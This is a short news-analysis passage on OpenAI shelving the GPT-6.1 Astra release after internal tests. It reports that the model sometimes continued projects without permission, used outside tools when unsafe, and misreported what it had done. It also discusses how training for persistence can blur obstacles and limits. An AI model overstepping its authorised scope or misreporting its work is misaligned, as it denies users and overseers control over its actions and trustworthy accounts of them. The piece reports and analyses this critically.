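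In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work.

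The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a difficult task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying inside its limits. A good human assistant manages both because she can usually tell an obstacle she should get round from a limit she should respect. She tries again if a web page fails to load, but stops if it asks for a password that nobody has given her. A developer who rewards finished tasks teaches persistence in both cases unless something else in the training distinguishes them.

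OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public did, which is an improvement on what happened with GPT-4o. The company plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. Press accounts of the decision describe the faulty behaviour but give no failure rates or release threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or how narrowly earlier models passed.
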